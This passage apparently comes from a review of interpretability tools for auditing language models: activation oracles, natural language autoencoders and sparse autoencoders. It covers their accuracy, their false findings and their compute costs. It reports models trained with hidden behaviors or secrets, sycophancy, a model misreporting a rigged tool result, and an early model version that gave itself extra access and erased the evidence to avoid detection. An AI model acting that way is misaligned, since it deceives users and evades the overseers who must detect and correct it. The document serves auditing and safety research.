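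Taboo rules out text inversion, the possibility that the oracle succeeds only by recovering nearby text from the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that the text in its version of the task never contains the secret word, so recovering that text could only produce a wrong answer. All four oracles in that study beat the one-in-twenty rate expected without activations. The side-constraint test rules out text inversion less firmly, because its prompt contains the instruction in encoded form. An oracle built from Llama might recover some of the code and decode it.

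The oracle method was also simpler than the earlier ones, which used up to four steps that researchers had tuned by hand for each test. It used one question, which the researchers chose from two candidates by trying both on separate prompts. On two of the three tests, the oracle beat the best method without access to internals, which had the target complete a user's message beginning "The secret is...", much like user sampling in AuditBench.

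Techniques of this kind lost to the oracle in the secret-keeping tests but clearly beat it in AuditBench. One likely reason is that the oracle was given a question written for the secret in the secret-keeping tests, but the same default question about every model in AuditBench. If so, its success with secrets is weak evidence of how well it would do when nobody knows what to ask. An SAE doesn't need a question, but the AuditBench agents still had to recognize which of its features mattered, and they usually didn't.

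### Do planted behaviors leave readable traces?

All of these results on model organisms could exaggerate what the tools would find in an audit of a real model. Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves a trace of that subject in its activations even on unrelated text, often within the first few tokens. Plausibly, if every training example concerns risky investments, the model can do slightly better by representing investments all the time, and nothing in the training discourages this. A tool could then find the subject in the activations on almost any text. A behavior that emerged during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

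Researchers try to weaken the trace by mixing in ordinary conversations where the subject is irrelevant. These made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and user gender models, so the objection is weaker for those tests, though some of the trace may remain.

Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that a half-and-half mixture isn't enough. They fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, with ordinary chat as half of the data. The oracle again received only the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. A GPT-5 agent read ten of the oracle's answers and proposed what the training had been about. Its proposals scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject without noticing that the advice was bad. An earlier method designed for such differences scored about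 the same, and methods without access to the models' internals scored slightly lower.

This is closer to open-ended discovery than the secret-keeping tests are, because the question to the oracle was very broad. But a joke about a barista and a physicist has nothing to do with finance or medicine, so the oracle was probably reading the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues describe. Five of the six models also showed almost no misbehavior outside their subject, so there may have been little more for the agent to find.

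Planted information isn't always easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, shuffling details such as nationality and favorite food so that nobody could guess them from the name. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people. Oracles trained on the original models got about 14% right for the three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models did barely better than chance on yes/no versions of the same questions, so they may not have stored the facts in a form that is easy to find in their activations.

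Both an SAE and an oracle can benefit from a trace, but perhaps not equally. An SAE very likely has a feature for a common concept such as finance, but it might split an unusual combination, such as skepticism toward laws about AI, into separate features.

Some evidence from behaviors that nobody planted is less favorable to both tools. In the prediction test in *Would this change your answer?*, an oracle, an NLA and an SAE all failed to help, although Karvonen and colleagues had chosen each tool because it had already helped in auditing games with fine-tuned models. The result held for two target models and for agents from three model families.

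This would be expected if planted behaviors are easier to read, but the task was different too, since the agent only had to judge a proposed cause. Most of the behaviors were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and the researchers suggest that more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations. Running the same prediction task on the AuditBench models would help separate the effect of planting from the effect of the task. If the tools helped there, their earlier success was probably due to the planting, and if they didn't, the task more likely explains the difference.

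## False findings and how they are checked

A convincing false finding can misdirect the rest of an audit, whereas a tool that finds nothing only wastes some of the auditor's time. SAEs and decoders both lead to false findings, but the errors arise at different points.

### Where the errors enter

An SAE computes feature strengths with a simple calculation that always gives the same result for the same activation and can't introduce plausible but invented details. Errors arise when a person or a model decides what a feature stands for, as with the feature labeled "belt" that fired on talk of experience. An investigator who doubts a label can read the passages that activate the feature.

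A decoder does the interpreting itself, so it may confabulate, or make a specific statement that the activation doesn't support. It may also answer from nearby text that it has recovered (text inversion) or from what it learned in its own training. Answers from either source are often true, so investigators can easily mistake them for successes. If a decoder reports that the target model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from earlier tokens, which the investigator could have read directly.

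| Error | Example | A way to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread SAE feature | A label says "belt" for a feature about experience | Read more passages where the feature fires |
| Confabulation | A description names a king the text never mentions | Compare it with the text, other samples and nearby tokens |
| Text inversion | An oracle repeats a phrase from just before the activation | Supply identical tokens from different contexts |
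| Answer from memory | An oracle describes a censored event it already knew about | Ask the same question without activations |
| Blind spot | An oracle built from a model with a bias never reports that bias | Use an oracle built from an earlier version |

### Oracles on unfamiliar tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those in their training. They first questioned an oracle about the target's written reasoning on 33 problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A judge model rated 49.4% of the 77 answers vague or generic, and such answers are of little use because they cannot be proved wrong. The more specific answers were often mistaken. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer mentioned the letters of the word "BANANA", which involves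 similar mathematics but does not appear in the problem.

They then designed three tasks on which text inversion can't help. In one, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The correct number may have been among its less likely guesses, but the researchers didn't test this rigorously.

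Another task concerned sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers found prompts on which Qwen3 32B changed its answer to match a preference the user had expressed, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish this reasoning from reasoning on the same prompts without the stated preference. Its best AUC was 0.60. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With only ten prompts of each kind, 0.60 is hard to tell apart from guessing.

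The last task tests for text inversion most directly. The target received either a complete problem, such as one about a 25-by-10-meter pool, or a version missing necessary information, such as one that gave only the pool's area. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, like "No, because it's a", that appeared in the target's reasoning about both versions. Each phrase had the same tokens in both versions, but its activations differed because the preceding context was different. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never identified what the incomplete problems lacked.

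This is strong evidence that the oracle's answers depended mostly on the tokens. It is weaker evidence that the oracle missed information in the activations, because the target model may not have detected the gap, in which case its activations might not represent it. If a simple classifier could separate the two versions using the same activations, that would show they contained information the oracle could have used.

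The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one case, the edit made the target check 17 × 23 = 391 using the last digit instead of an algebraic identity. The oracle's answer reflected the change, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the activations the oracle read.

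The memory problem appeared when Jakkli and colleagues studied subjects that Qwen3 models lie about or refuse to discuss, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle's answers correctly described the target as hiding information. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the same model and has the same historical information. It sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, and an ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well on most prompts. The researchers infer that training the oracle to answer questions had partly undone its censorship. They recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

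One success is hard to explain by text inversion or memory. Researchers steered a target model toward talking like a pirate, so weakly that its text hardly changed. A language model that read the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. So oracles can read something beyond the text, at least when researchers add a clear direction to the activations.

### Better training and repeated sampling

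Bauer and colleagues agree that the original oracles are vague and often wrong, but they think some of the near-chance results come from the scoring. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUC of 0.83. The two scores differ because the oracle tends to answer "no" to everything. For example, if it gives "yes" a probability of 30% on sycophantic replies and 10% on others, it will usually answer "no" to both, but the probabilities can still be used to tell the replies apart.

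This can't fully explain the earlier result on sycophancy, since the 0.60 reported there was also an AUC. The two studies used different setups, so it is still unclear how well oracles detect sycophancy. A high AUC is also less useful in open-ended discovery than in a benchmark, because an investigator with a single strange transcript sees only the oracle's "no" and needs comparison cases to know that a 30% chance of "yes" is unusually high.

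Bauer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the question-and-answer data from Pan and colleagues. Many of its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, which could teach an oracle to guess. To replace this data, they have a language model split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, it might ask which method the target is about to try, before the text has mentioned one.

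Bauer and colleagues measured the effect on AObench, a set of eleven tests they built with text inversion in mind. One test supplies identical tokens from different contexts. On a scale where 0 is chance, the original training recipe scored 0.244, and the new questions alone raised this to 0.310. Reading more layers, training on text the target itself had written, and adding the activations at greater strength brought the score to 0.435. The specificity of answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205 on the same kind of scale. The new questions at first made hallucinations more noticeable, because specific false claims are easier to detect, but the later changes reduced them. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial.

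They also trained a model in the same way on the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they ran this comparison early and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would still help show what a particular activation contains, but they would be less useful for monitoring a model whose text is available.

Consensus sampling needs no new training. The investigator asks the oracle the same question ten times, with random variation in its answers, and keeps an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word game, this raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of items passed. Out of 100 secret words, the oracle would name about 18 correctly, with roughly one error, compared with about 47 correctly without the filter. The method therefore discards more than half of the correct answers, which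 an auditor who needs only a few reliable leads may accept.

Checking for agreement also catches only errors that vary between samples. The oracle that kept answering 10 or 12 to arithmetic problems might well give the same answer in every sample. An oracle that is consistently wrong would pass the filter, and training an oracle on the wrong model can produce consistent errors.

### Oracles built from an altered model

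In most tests, researchers train an oracle on an ordinary model and then use it on a copy with a planted behavior. In a real audit, there may be no version without the behavior, especially if it emerged gradually during the original training. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues therefore trained oracles on versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, that already had a planted behavior. One version favored Italian food and another kept bringing up military submarines.

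The researchers tested each oracle on several versions of both models. In an earlier study, they had trained the versions of each model with different methods to show the same behavior equally often. The prompts had nothing to do with food or submarines, and a language model tried to identify the behavior from the oracle's answers. The Italian food oracle was consistently worse than an oracle trained on an ordinary model at detecting the taste for Italian food, but about as good at detecting the submarine fixation. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. Each oracle had therefore lost some of its ability to report one particular behavior, and a test on other behaviors would not have revealed this.

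The researchers suggest a simple explanation. Write a model's activation on text x as

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the model's average activation and δ(x) is what is particular to that text. The oracle's training questions concern the text, so their answers depend on δ(x), and the oracle learns to ignore μ. A model with a taste for Italian food has an extra part:

h(x) = μ + q(x) + δ(x)

Here q(x) represents Italian food. Its strength may vary between texts, but it is present throughout training and no answer mentions it, so the oracle learns to ignore it along with μ. An oracle trained on an ordinary model can still report q(x), because q(x) was not constantly present during that oracle's training.

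This fits the results of Bersia and Gaintseva, whose oracles missed the secret word of the model they had trained on. Even when a judge also gave credit for closely related words, those oracles succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 99% for an oracle trained on the original model. The failing oracles were also usually confident, so consensus sampling would probably not have exposed their errors. The differences between oracles were smaller for target models trained to refuse any request for the secret, and all of the oracles did worse on those models.

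Fornasiere and colleagues call their experiment a worst case because the models fully expressed the behavior before the oracle's training began. They don't know how an oracle trained on an early version of a model would perform if the behavior developed gradually afterward. They recommend that researchers also report results for oracles trained on the same model they are studying.

An NLA could similarly miss a concept that has the same strength everywhere. Its reconstructor can include μ in every estimate regardless of the description, so the verbalizer would not improve the reconstruction by mentioning that concept. Mentioning a concept whose strength varies would still help. The NLA in the audit for reward-model bias started from the altered model and named the bias, so an NLA built this way can at least sometimes report what the model it started from had learned.

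### Which NLA claims to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each of the NLA's claims against that text. The text supported about 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, on a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention.

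The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the ten descriptions included each claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were more often true, so in practice the researchers look for themes and repetition and give little weight to a detail that appears once. Repetition isn't proof, though, because a claim the verbalizer tends to make regardless of its input would also recur.

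Smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The rate was highest for Qwen2.5-7B, which is consistent with the Carthage experiments on that model. The descriptions were still informative, since a model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, when a passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA's output correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming up but contained three different invented names.

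These rates need careful interpretation, because a claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. A judge given only the prompt would mark as unsupported both the plan to end the couplet with "rabbit" and the belief that an English-speaking user was Russian. In open-ended discovery, the most valuable claims are often ones that the text can't confirm. The error rates measure how often an NLA misdescribes text, and researchers can only guess whether it is more or less reliable about the model's unstated plans and beliefs.

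The effect of more training on false claims also differs between studies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three small open models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In the Carthage experiments, the normal NLA's share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Model size may explain the difference, but no study has varied it while keeping the rest of the training the same.

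### Why reconstruction lets errors through

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor can be used to detect false claims, since a false claim shouldn't help it rebuild the activation. They deleted one claim at a time. On average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false but relevant claim hurt more than removing an unrelated one. The effect was too noisy to judge individual claims.

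*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that a false claim in an account of an activation can have almost no effect on the reconstruction. The study made fluent copies of accurate accounts, changing one claim in each to make it false. A stand-in for the reconstructor matched the original accounts to the right activation among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and the falsified accounts 94.9% of the time. Changing the claim moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the true activation, compared with 23.86 degrees for substituting an account of a different activation. This is direct evidence for Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. They compare the problem to a model's written reasoning, which people may mistake for a record of how it reached an answer.

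Part of the reason may be that reconstruction depends mostly on the last paragraph of an NLA description, which is usually about the last token. Removing that paragraph damages reconstruction far more than removing everything else. In a side experiment to the Carthage study, the researchers cut the warm-start summaries down to their last paragraph, and the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. This would also explain how the NLA that began with false summaries reconstructed so well, because even those summaries nearly always quoted the final word correctly. If reconstruction depends mostly on the last paragraph, training puts little pressure on the NLA to correct claims about the rest of the text.

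Lek and colleagues identify another weakness, which is that a true and useful description can earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The correct description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But if the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its average squared error is (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2 without the description and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 with it. No other guess of length 1 does better.

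Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, a description of the activation as horizontal is enough to identify it as right, so training now rewards that description. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims. It still doesn't reward truth directly, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may favor unsupported wording.

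Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth directly for the last 50 steps of training. A judge model compared each description with the text and with four continuations sampled from the target model, then rewarded accurate, specific claims and penalized false ones. This substantially improved accuracy and did little harm to results on their other tests, except that the NLA became less likely to name a concept they had added to the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the NLA learned to avoid errors by being vague. For example, the baseline NLA described one passage as a "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC", while this version called it a music listing with "informal update elements".

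For discovery, the more important limitation is that the judge was told to ignore claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. Such claims didn't affect the score, so a verbalizer trained to use its limited space well might replace a speculative remark about the model with a safe fact about the text. The drop in naming added concepts is weak evidence of this, though it could have other causes.

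### Checking an NLA with SAE features

A separate tool can check a decoder's output in ways that the decoder's own training can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the results of tools it had called. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt included a statement that users couldn't see the tool's output, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

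There were at least two explanations. The model might have decided to deceive the user about what the tool returned, or it might have trusted its own arithmetic. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. They also mentioned deception and awareness of an error, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it wrote the answer and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

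They then tested this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output and trace that influence back through the text. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the original problem, before any tool call. Another, for numbers ending in 92, was active on the tool's result. When the model wrote its answer, attention drew on both features, but more on the one for 91.

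The graph strongly supports the claim that the model calculated 491 in advance. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a model could retrieve its own answer either honestly or in order to mislead. The conclusion about deception depends on when certain words appeared in the NLA's descriptions. A deception-related feature that stayed off until the final answer would have been useful further evidence.

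An investigator using an attribution graph has to choose a specific output to explain and, if the graph is large, know which features to look for. In this case, the NLA's explanation suggested looking for an answer computed in advance. The features provided a separate check, because they came from a simple calculation that the NLA's explanation could not have influenced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order, using NLAs to propose hypotheses with little effort and then testing them with more demanding methods.

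Agreement between the tools is limited evidence. Language models usually write both the SAE labels and the summaries for an NLA's warm start by reading text. If those language models tend to overlook the same kind of concept, both tools may miss it or describe it in the same misleading way. A broad feature also can't confirm a detailed claim. A feature for Russian could support the idea that the model was representing something Russian, but it couldn't show that the model believed the user was Russian.

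### Use in system cards

Anthropic's audits in 2026 used both tools, mostly to explain behavior that had already attracted attention. For Opus 4.6, auditors used NLAs to help investigate the misreported tool result and the language-switching case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also planned to use NLAs in later audits to check whether models were aware of being tested without saying so.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) used both activation decoders and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used attribution to find the features that mattered to an output, with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In one investigation, an early version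 of the model found a way to give itself more access than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLA descriptions characterized removing the evidence as a way to avoid detection and parts of the exploit as designed to look harmless.

The exploit and the cleanup are visible in the model's actions without an NLA. The NLA adds a motive, which is more important for judging the model but harder to confirm. If the SAE feature labeled "avoiding suspicion" was active during the cleanup, that would be partial support for the motive from a tool that doesn't write its own explanations. The case for a motive is weaker when the output contains no sign of it, as with the apparent reasoning about a grader in Claude Opus 4.8.

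Anthropic has released newer models since then, so the examples from earlier models may not reflect the company's current practice. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest of the newer models' system cards in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

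## Labor and compute per finding

An auditor who has to choose a tool also needs to know what each confirmed finding will cost. One way to define this is:

cost per finding = (building + reading + interpreting + checking) / confirmed findings

Building a tool includes training it, labeling its features and tuning how it presents its output. Reading turns activations into feature strengths or text. Interpreting means forming a hypothesis from that output, and checking means testing every hypothesis, including the wrong ones. A tool that takes a lot of labor and compute to build can still require little per finding if it leads to many findings or if many audits share it.

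Published figures cover only part of the labor and compute per finding. Studies often report training compute in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for an hour), and some report the number of tokens that a decoder or an investigator agent writes. They rarely report how much work it takes to check the findings. Sheshadri et al., Karvonen et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. don't report human hours for SAEs or decoders, so readers can't directly compare the labor each method requires from their results.

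### Training

Oracles take little compute to train. Karvonen and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to a copy of the target, and they recomputed activations as needed instead of storing them. An NLA takes more because it requires training two language models, one of which must write several long descriptions of each activation. Anthropic reports a figure for this, as does ceselder in an independent replication, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*.

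| Tool | Target model | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100-hours |
| Activation oracle | Gemma 2 9B | 12 H100-hours |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 H200-hours |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma 3 27B | 576 H100-hours |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Qwen3.6-27B | about 440 B200-hours |
| One SAE, average over a suite | Gemma 2 | very roughly 110 H100-hours |

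The first NLA figure comes from 1.5 days on 16 chips, and the second from 600 steps of about 440 seconds each on six chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, and a B200 is much faster than either.

All the decoder figures underestimate the total compute. The NLA figures leave out the warm start, and the oracle figures cover only the final run. Karvonen and colleagues also tried six learning rates on Gemma 2 9B, which would have taken about 72 H100-hours if each trial was as long as the final run.

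Stopping an NLA's training early might save money without hurting discovery. In ceselder's run, the first 100 steps took about 73 B200-hours and raised the fraction of variance explained from 53% to 72.6%. The next 490 steps took about 360 B200-hours and added only 5 percentage points. ceselder guesses that the version from step 300 is the most useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can also push out details that an auditor would want.

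The SAE figure in the table is an estimate, because developers usually report the compute used for a whole suite of SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features, each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The suite took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of the compute for Gemma 2 9B according to Google DeepMind (2024). GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so a fifth of that is about 6 × 10²². An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, the suite would take about 44,000 H100-hours, or about 110 per SAE.

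The range around that average is wide because training an SAE takes more compute as its dictionary grows. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with 16,000 to a million features, and calls comprehensive suites resource-intensive compared with simpler methods such as steering vectors. The suites also need a lot of storage. The first Gemma Scope suite required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations, and the second involved about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

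An auditor may not need a whole suite, but choosing a single layer is risky, as the audit for reward-model bias showed. One oracle can cover several layers, while training separate NLAs for Gemma 3 27B at four depths would take about 2,300 H100-hours at the reported rate, not counting any warm starts.

### Labeling the features

An SAE's features also need labels before anyone can search them efficiently. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labeling and scoring 1.5 million features from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Much of the saving came from scoring labels by detection instead of simulation. For a million features, detection with Claude cost about $2,540 and simulation about $96,000.

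At the same prices, labeling and scoring the 12 million working features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE would cost about $71,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about $3,400 with the smaller GPT-4o mini. This is a one-time cost for each dictionary, and an auditor can avoid most of it by labeling only the features active on the texts of interest. With GPT-4o mini, 100,000 labels would cost about $16, although the auditor would still have to run the target model on a large corpus to collect examples.

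Cheap labels can be poor, but EleutherAI found that showing the labeling model examples from the whole range of a feature's activation strengths improves them at almost no extra cost. Labels made only from the strongest examples were too narrow. Giving the model other kinds of information didn't significantly help, and asking it to reason step by step made its labels vaguer.

### Reading a transcript

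Running an SAE takes far less compute than running an NLA. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, has 27 billion parameters and activations of 5,120 numbers. An SAE with 262,144 features encodes each activation by multiplying it by one matrix, which takes 5,120 × 262,144, or about 1.3 billion, multiplications. A language model uses roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it writes, and an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation. An NLA with 27 billion parameters therefore uses 27 billion × 500, or 13.5 trillion, multiplications per activation, about 10,000 times as many as the SAE.

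The target needs about 27 billion multiplications per token. Running the SAE on every token therefore adds about 5% to the target's computation, while running the NLA on every token multiplies it by about 500. This is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to apply NLAs to every token a large model processes in a reinforcement learning run, though SAEs might scale to this.

Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require the NLA to write 5 million tokens. The researchers regard full coverage as impractical beyond about this length, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Neuronpedia, a public service that hosts two of Anthropic's NLAs, by default allows each user 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request, so describing the whole transcript there would take more than five hours. Describing 50 random tokens, as in the study of unspoken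 test awareness, takes only about 25,000 tokens of output, but it can miss anything confined to a short passage.

The compute an oracle uses depends on how many questions the investigator asks. If the investigator divides the transcript into 200 passages of 50 tokens and asks one question about each, 30-token answers add up to 6,000 tokens, or 60,000 if the investigator samples each answer ten times to check for agreement. Asking twenty questions about each passage, with ten samples per answer, would take 1.2 million tokens, still less than a quarter of the NLA's output. The oracle needs less compute because it reads many activations at once and answers briefly, but its answers cover only the topics of those twenty questions.

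The SAE loses much of its advantage when a person has to read its output. The SAE used in AuditBench has about 121 active features per token, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. If each label is 30 tokens long, as EleutherAI's were on average, a complete list for one activation is about 3,600 tokens, seven times the length of an NLA description. Many features recur from token to token, so software can shorten the list considerably by grouping them. Investigators still have to do more of the selection themselves with an SAE, because an NLA description is already selective.

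### One behavior in AuditBench

The Anti-AI Regulation model in AuditBench allows a rough calculation of what each tool saves an investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent write 25,000 tokens per run, not counting the output of its tools, and then asked it for ten guesses. Sixteen runs therefore used 400,000 agent tokens and produced 160 guesses. Dividing both by the number of successful runs on the document-trained SFT version of the model gives:

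| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs | Agent tokens per success | Guesses to check per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 16 | 400,000 | 160 |
| SAE | 8 of 16 | 50,000 | 20 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 | about 28,600 | about 11 |
| Prefilling or text completion, with a helper model | 15 of 16 | about 26,700 | about 11 |

The figure for chat alone is very uncertain. With one success in 16 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 30%, or from 16 million tokens per success down to about 83,000.

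All 14 of the oracle's successful runs identified the same behavior, so they count as one finding. The tokens per success are better understood as the average number an auditor would use to get the first successful run, provided that the auditor could recognize it. In a real audit, someone would have to check the guesses to know which run had succeeded. The last column gives an idea of how much checking this could take, though many of the guesses would probably be repeats.

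The calculation also leaves out the labor and compute needed to build the tools, run them and read their output. Including the reading probably wouldn't change the ranking, because the SAE's output would have to add 175,000 tokens to every run, and the oracle's 325,000, for either tool to lose its advantage over chat alone. False leads are harder to account for, because an agent may spend most of a run on one and the token count doesn't show it.

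The bigger problem is that Sheshadri and colleagues presented this case because a tool made a difference in it. Across all 56 models, the agent used about 70,400 tokens per success with chat alone and about 43,100 with text completion and a helper. Tools that read activations compared best with chat on the models trained on documents and then by SFT not to confess. On those models, the agent used about 62,200 tokens per success with chat and an average of about 53,300 with the five activation-reading tools. On the KTO models, the same tools increased the number of tokens per success.

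The audit for reward-model bias allows a similar calculation, but only of runs per success. Agents without training data averaged about seven or eight runs per success with the NLA and more than 33 without it. The runs had no fixed token budget, so an agent with the NLA may have used more or fewer tokens per run than one without it.

### When reuse repays the training

A tool that costs B to build and saves s per finding pays for itself after B/s findings. If agent tokens cost $5 per million and an H200 rents for $3 an hour, training the Llama oracle costs $270. In the Anti-AI Regulation case, the oracle saves about 371,000 tokens per success, or $1.86, so it would take about 145 such findings to recover the training cost. If it saved only 8,900 tokens, the average for the five tools on the most favorable models, it would take about 6,000 findings.

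Savings in agent tokens alone are therefore a poor reason to train a decoder, but token counts leave out two other benefits. At $100 an hour, the oracle would pay for itself by saving an auditor three hours. A tool is also worth building if it leads to a serious finding that the auditor would otherwise have missed.

Sharing a tool between audits reduces the training compute per audit. One oracle can decode activations from every fine-tuned version of a model, so the 90 H200-hours of training for the Llama oracle come to about 1.6 H200-hours for each of the 56 models in AuditBench. Goodfire released its Llama SAE for free, as Anthropic did with its NLAs for open models, so auditors of those models need almost no compute for training.

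The developer of a new model can't rely on such releases and has to train the first tool itself. It may be able to reuse that tool on later versions of the same model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could apparently do with their NLAs. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for chat models by further training their SAEs for the original models, which was faster than starting again. But a model's representations may change enough that an old tool misses something new.

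Whether training or reading uses more compute also depends on how much the auditor reads. If one H100 can generate 2,000 tokens a second, an NLA takes about 42 minutes to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript. The 576 H100-hours used for training would be enough to read about 830 such transcripts. Training therefore uses most of the compute when someone audits one model on a few dozen transcripts. Reading would use most of it if they monitored a model continuously, which would give them a strong reason to prefer an SAE.

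### What people have to do

Most of the labor with an SAE goes into selecting features and interpreting them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler argue that the main bottleneck has moved from learning features to finding the interesting ones, because people can examine only a small fraction of a dictionary by hand. When EleutherAI compared human and automatic labels, one researcher labeled 35 features and the models labeled 350. Even after automatic labeling, the investigator has to filter out routine features and read examples for the rest.

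With an oracle, the investigator has to phrase questions instead. In one secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 extract the hidden instruction from the oracle's chatty answers. They could choose their questions by testing them against a known answer, which an investigator in an open-ended audit doesn't have. Still, a general question can save setup work. When they compared fine-tuned models with their originals, they used one fixed question, while the earlier method needed about 100 sampled replies to tune its steering strength for each task.

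An NLA doesn't need a question, but somebody has to read long descriptions, look for recurring themes and discard invented details. This gets harder as the NLA trains because its writing gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could use a language model for much of the reading, but to measure test awareness, they first had to write grading instructions that distinguished descriptions of a test from descriptions that merely mentioned an exam-like format. They found these instructions difficult to write, and they also had to check the grades by hand.

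It is hard to say which method takes less human time, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute. Reading twenty 50-word passages for one feature takes four minutes, so 100 features take almost seven hours. Reading a 375-word NLA description takes a minute and a half, so 100 descriptions take two and a half hours. But if each description makes five claims and each claim takes a minute to check against the text, checking adds more than eight hours. With these figures, the NLA is faster only if the investigator can ignore most of its claims, which is risky when the aim is to find something unexpected.

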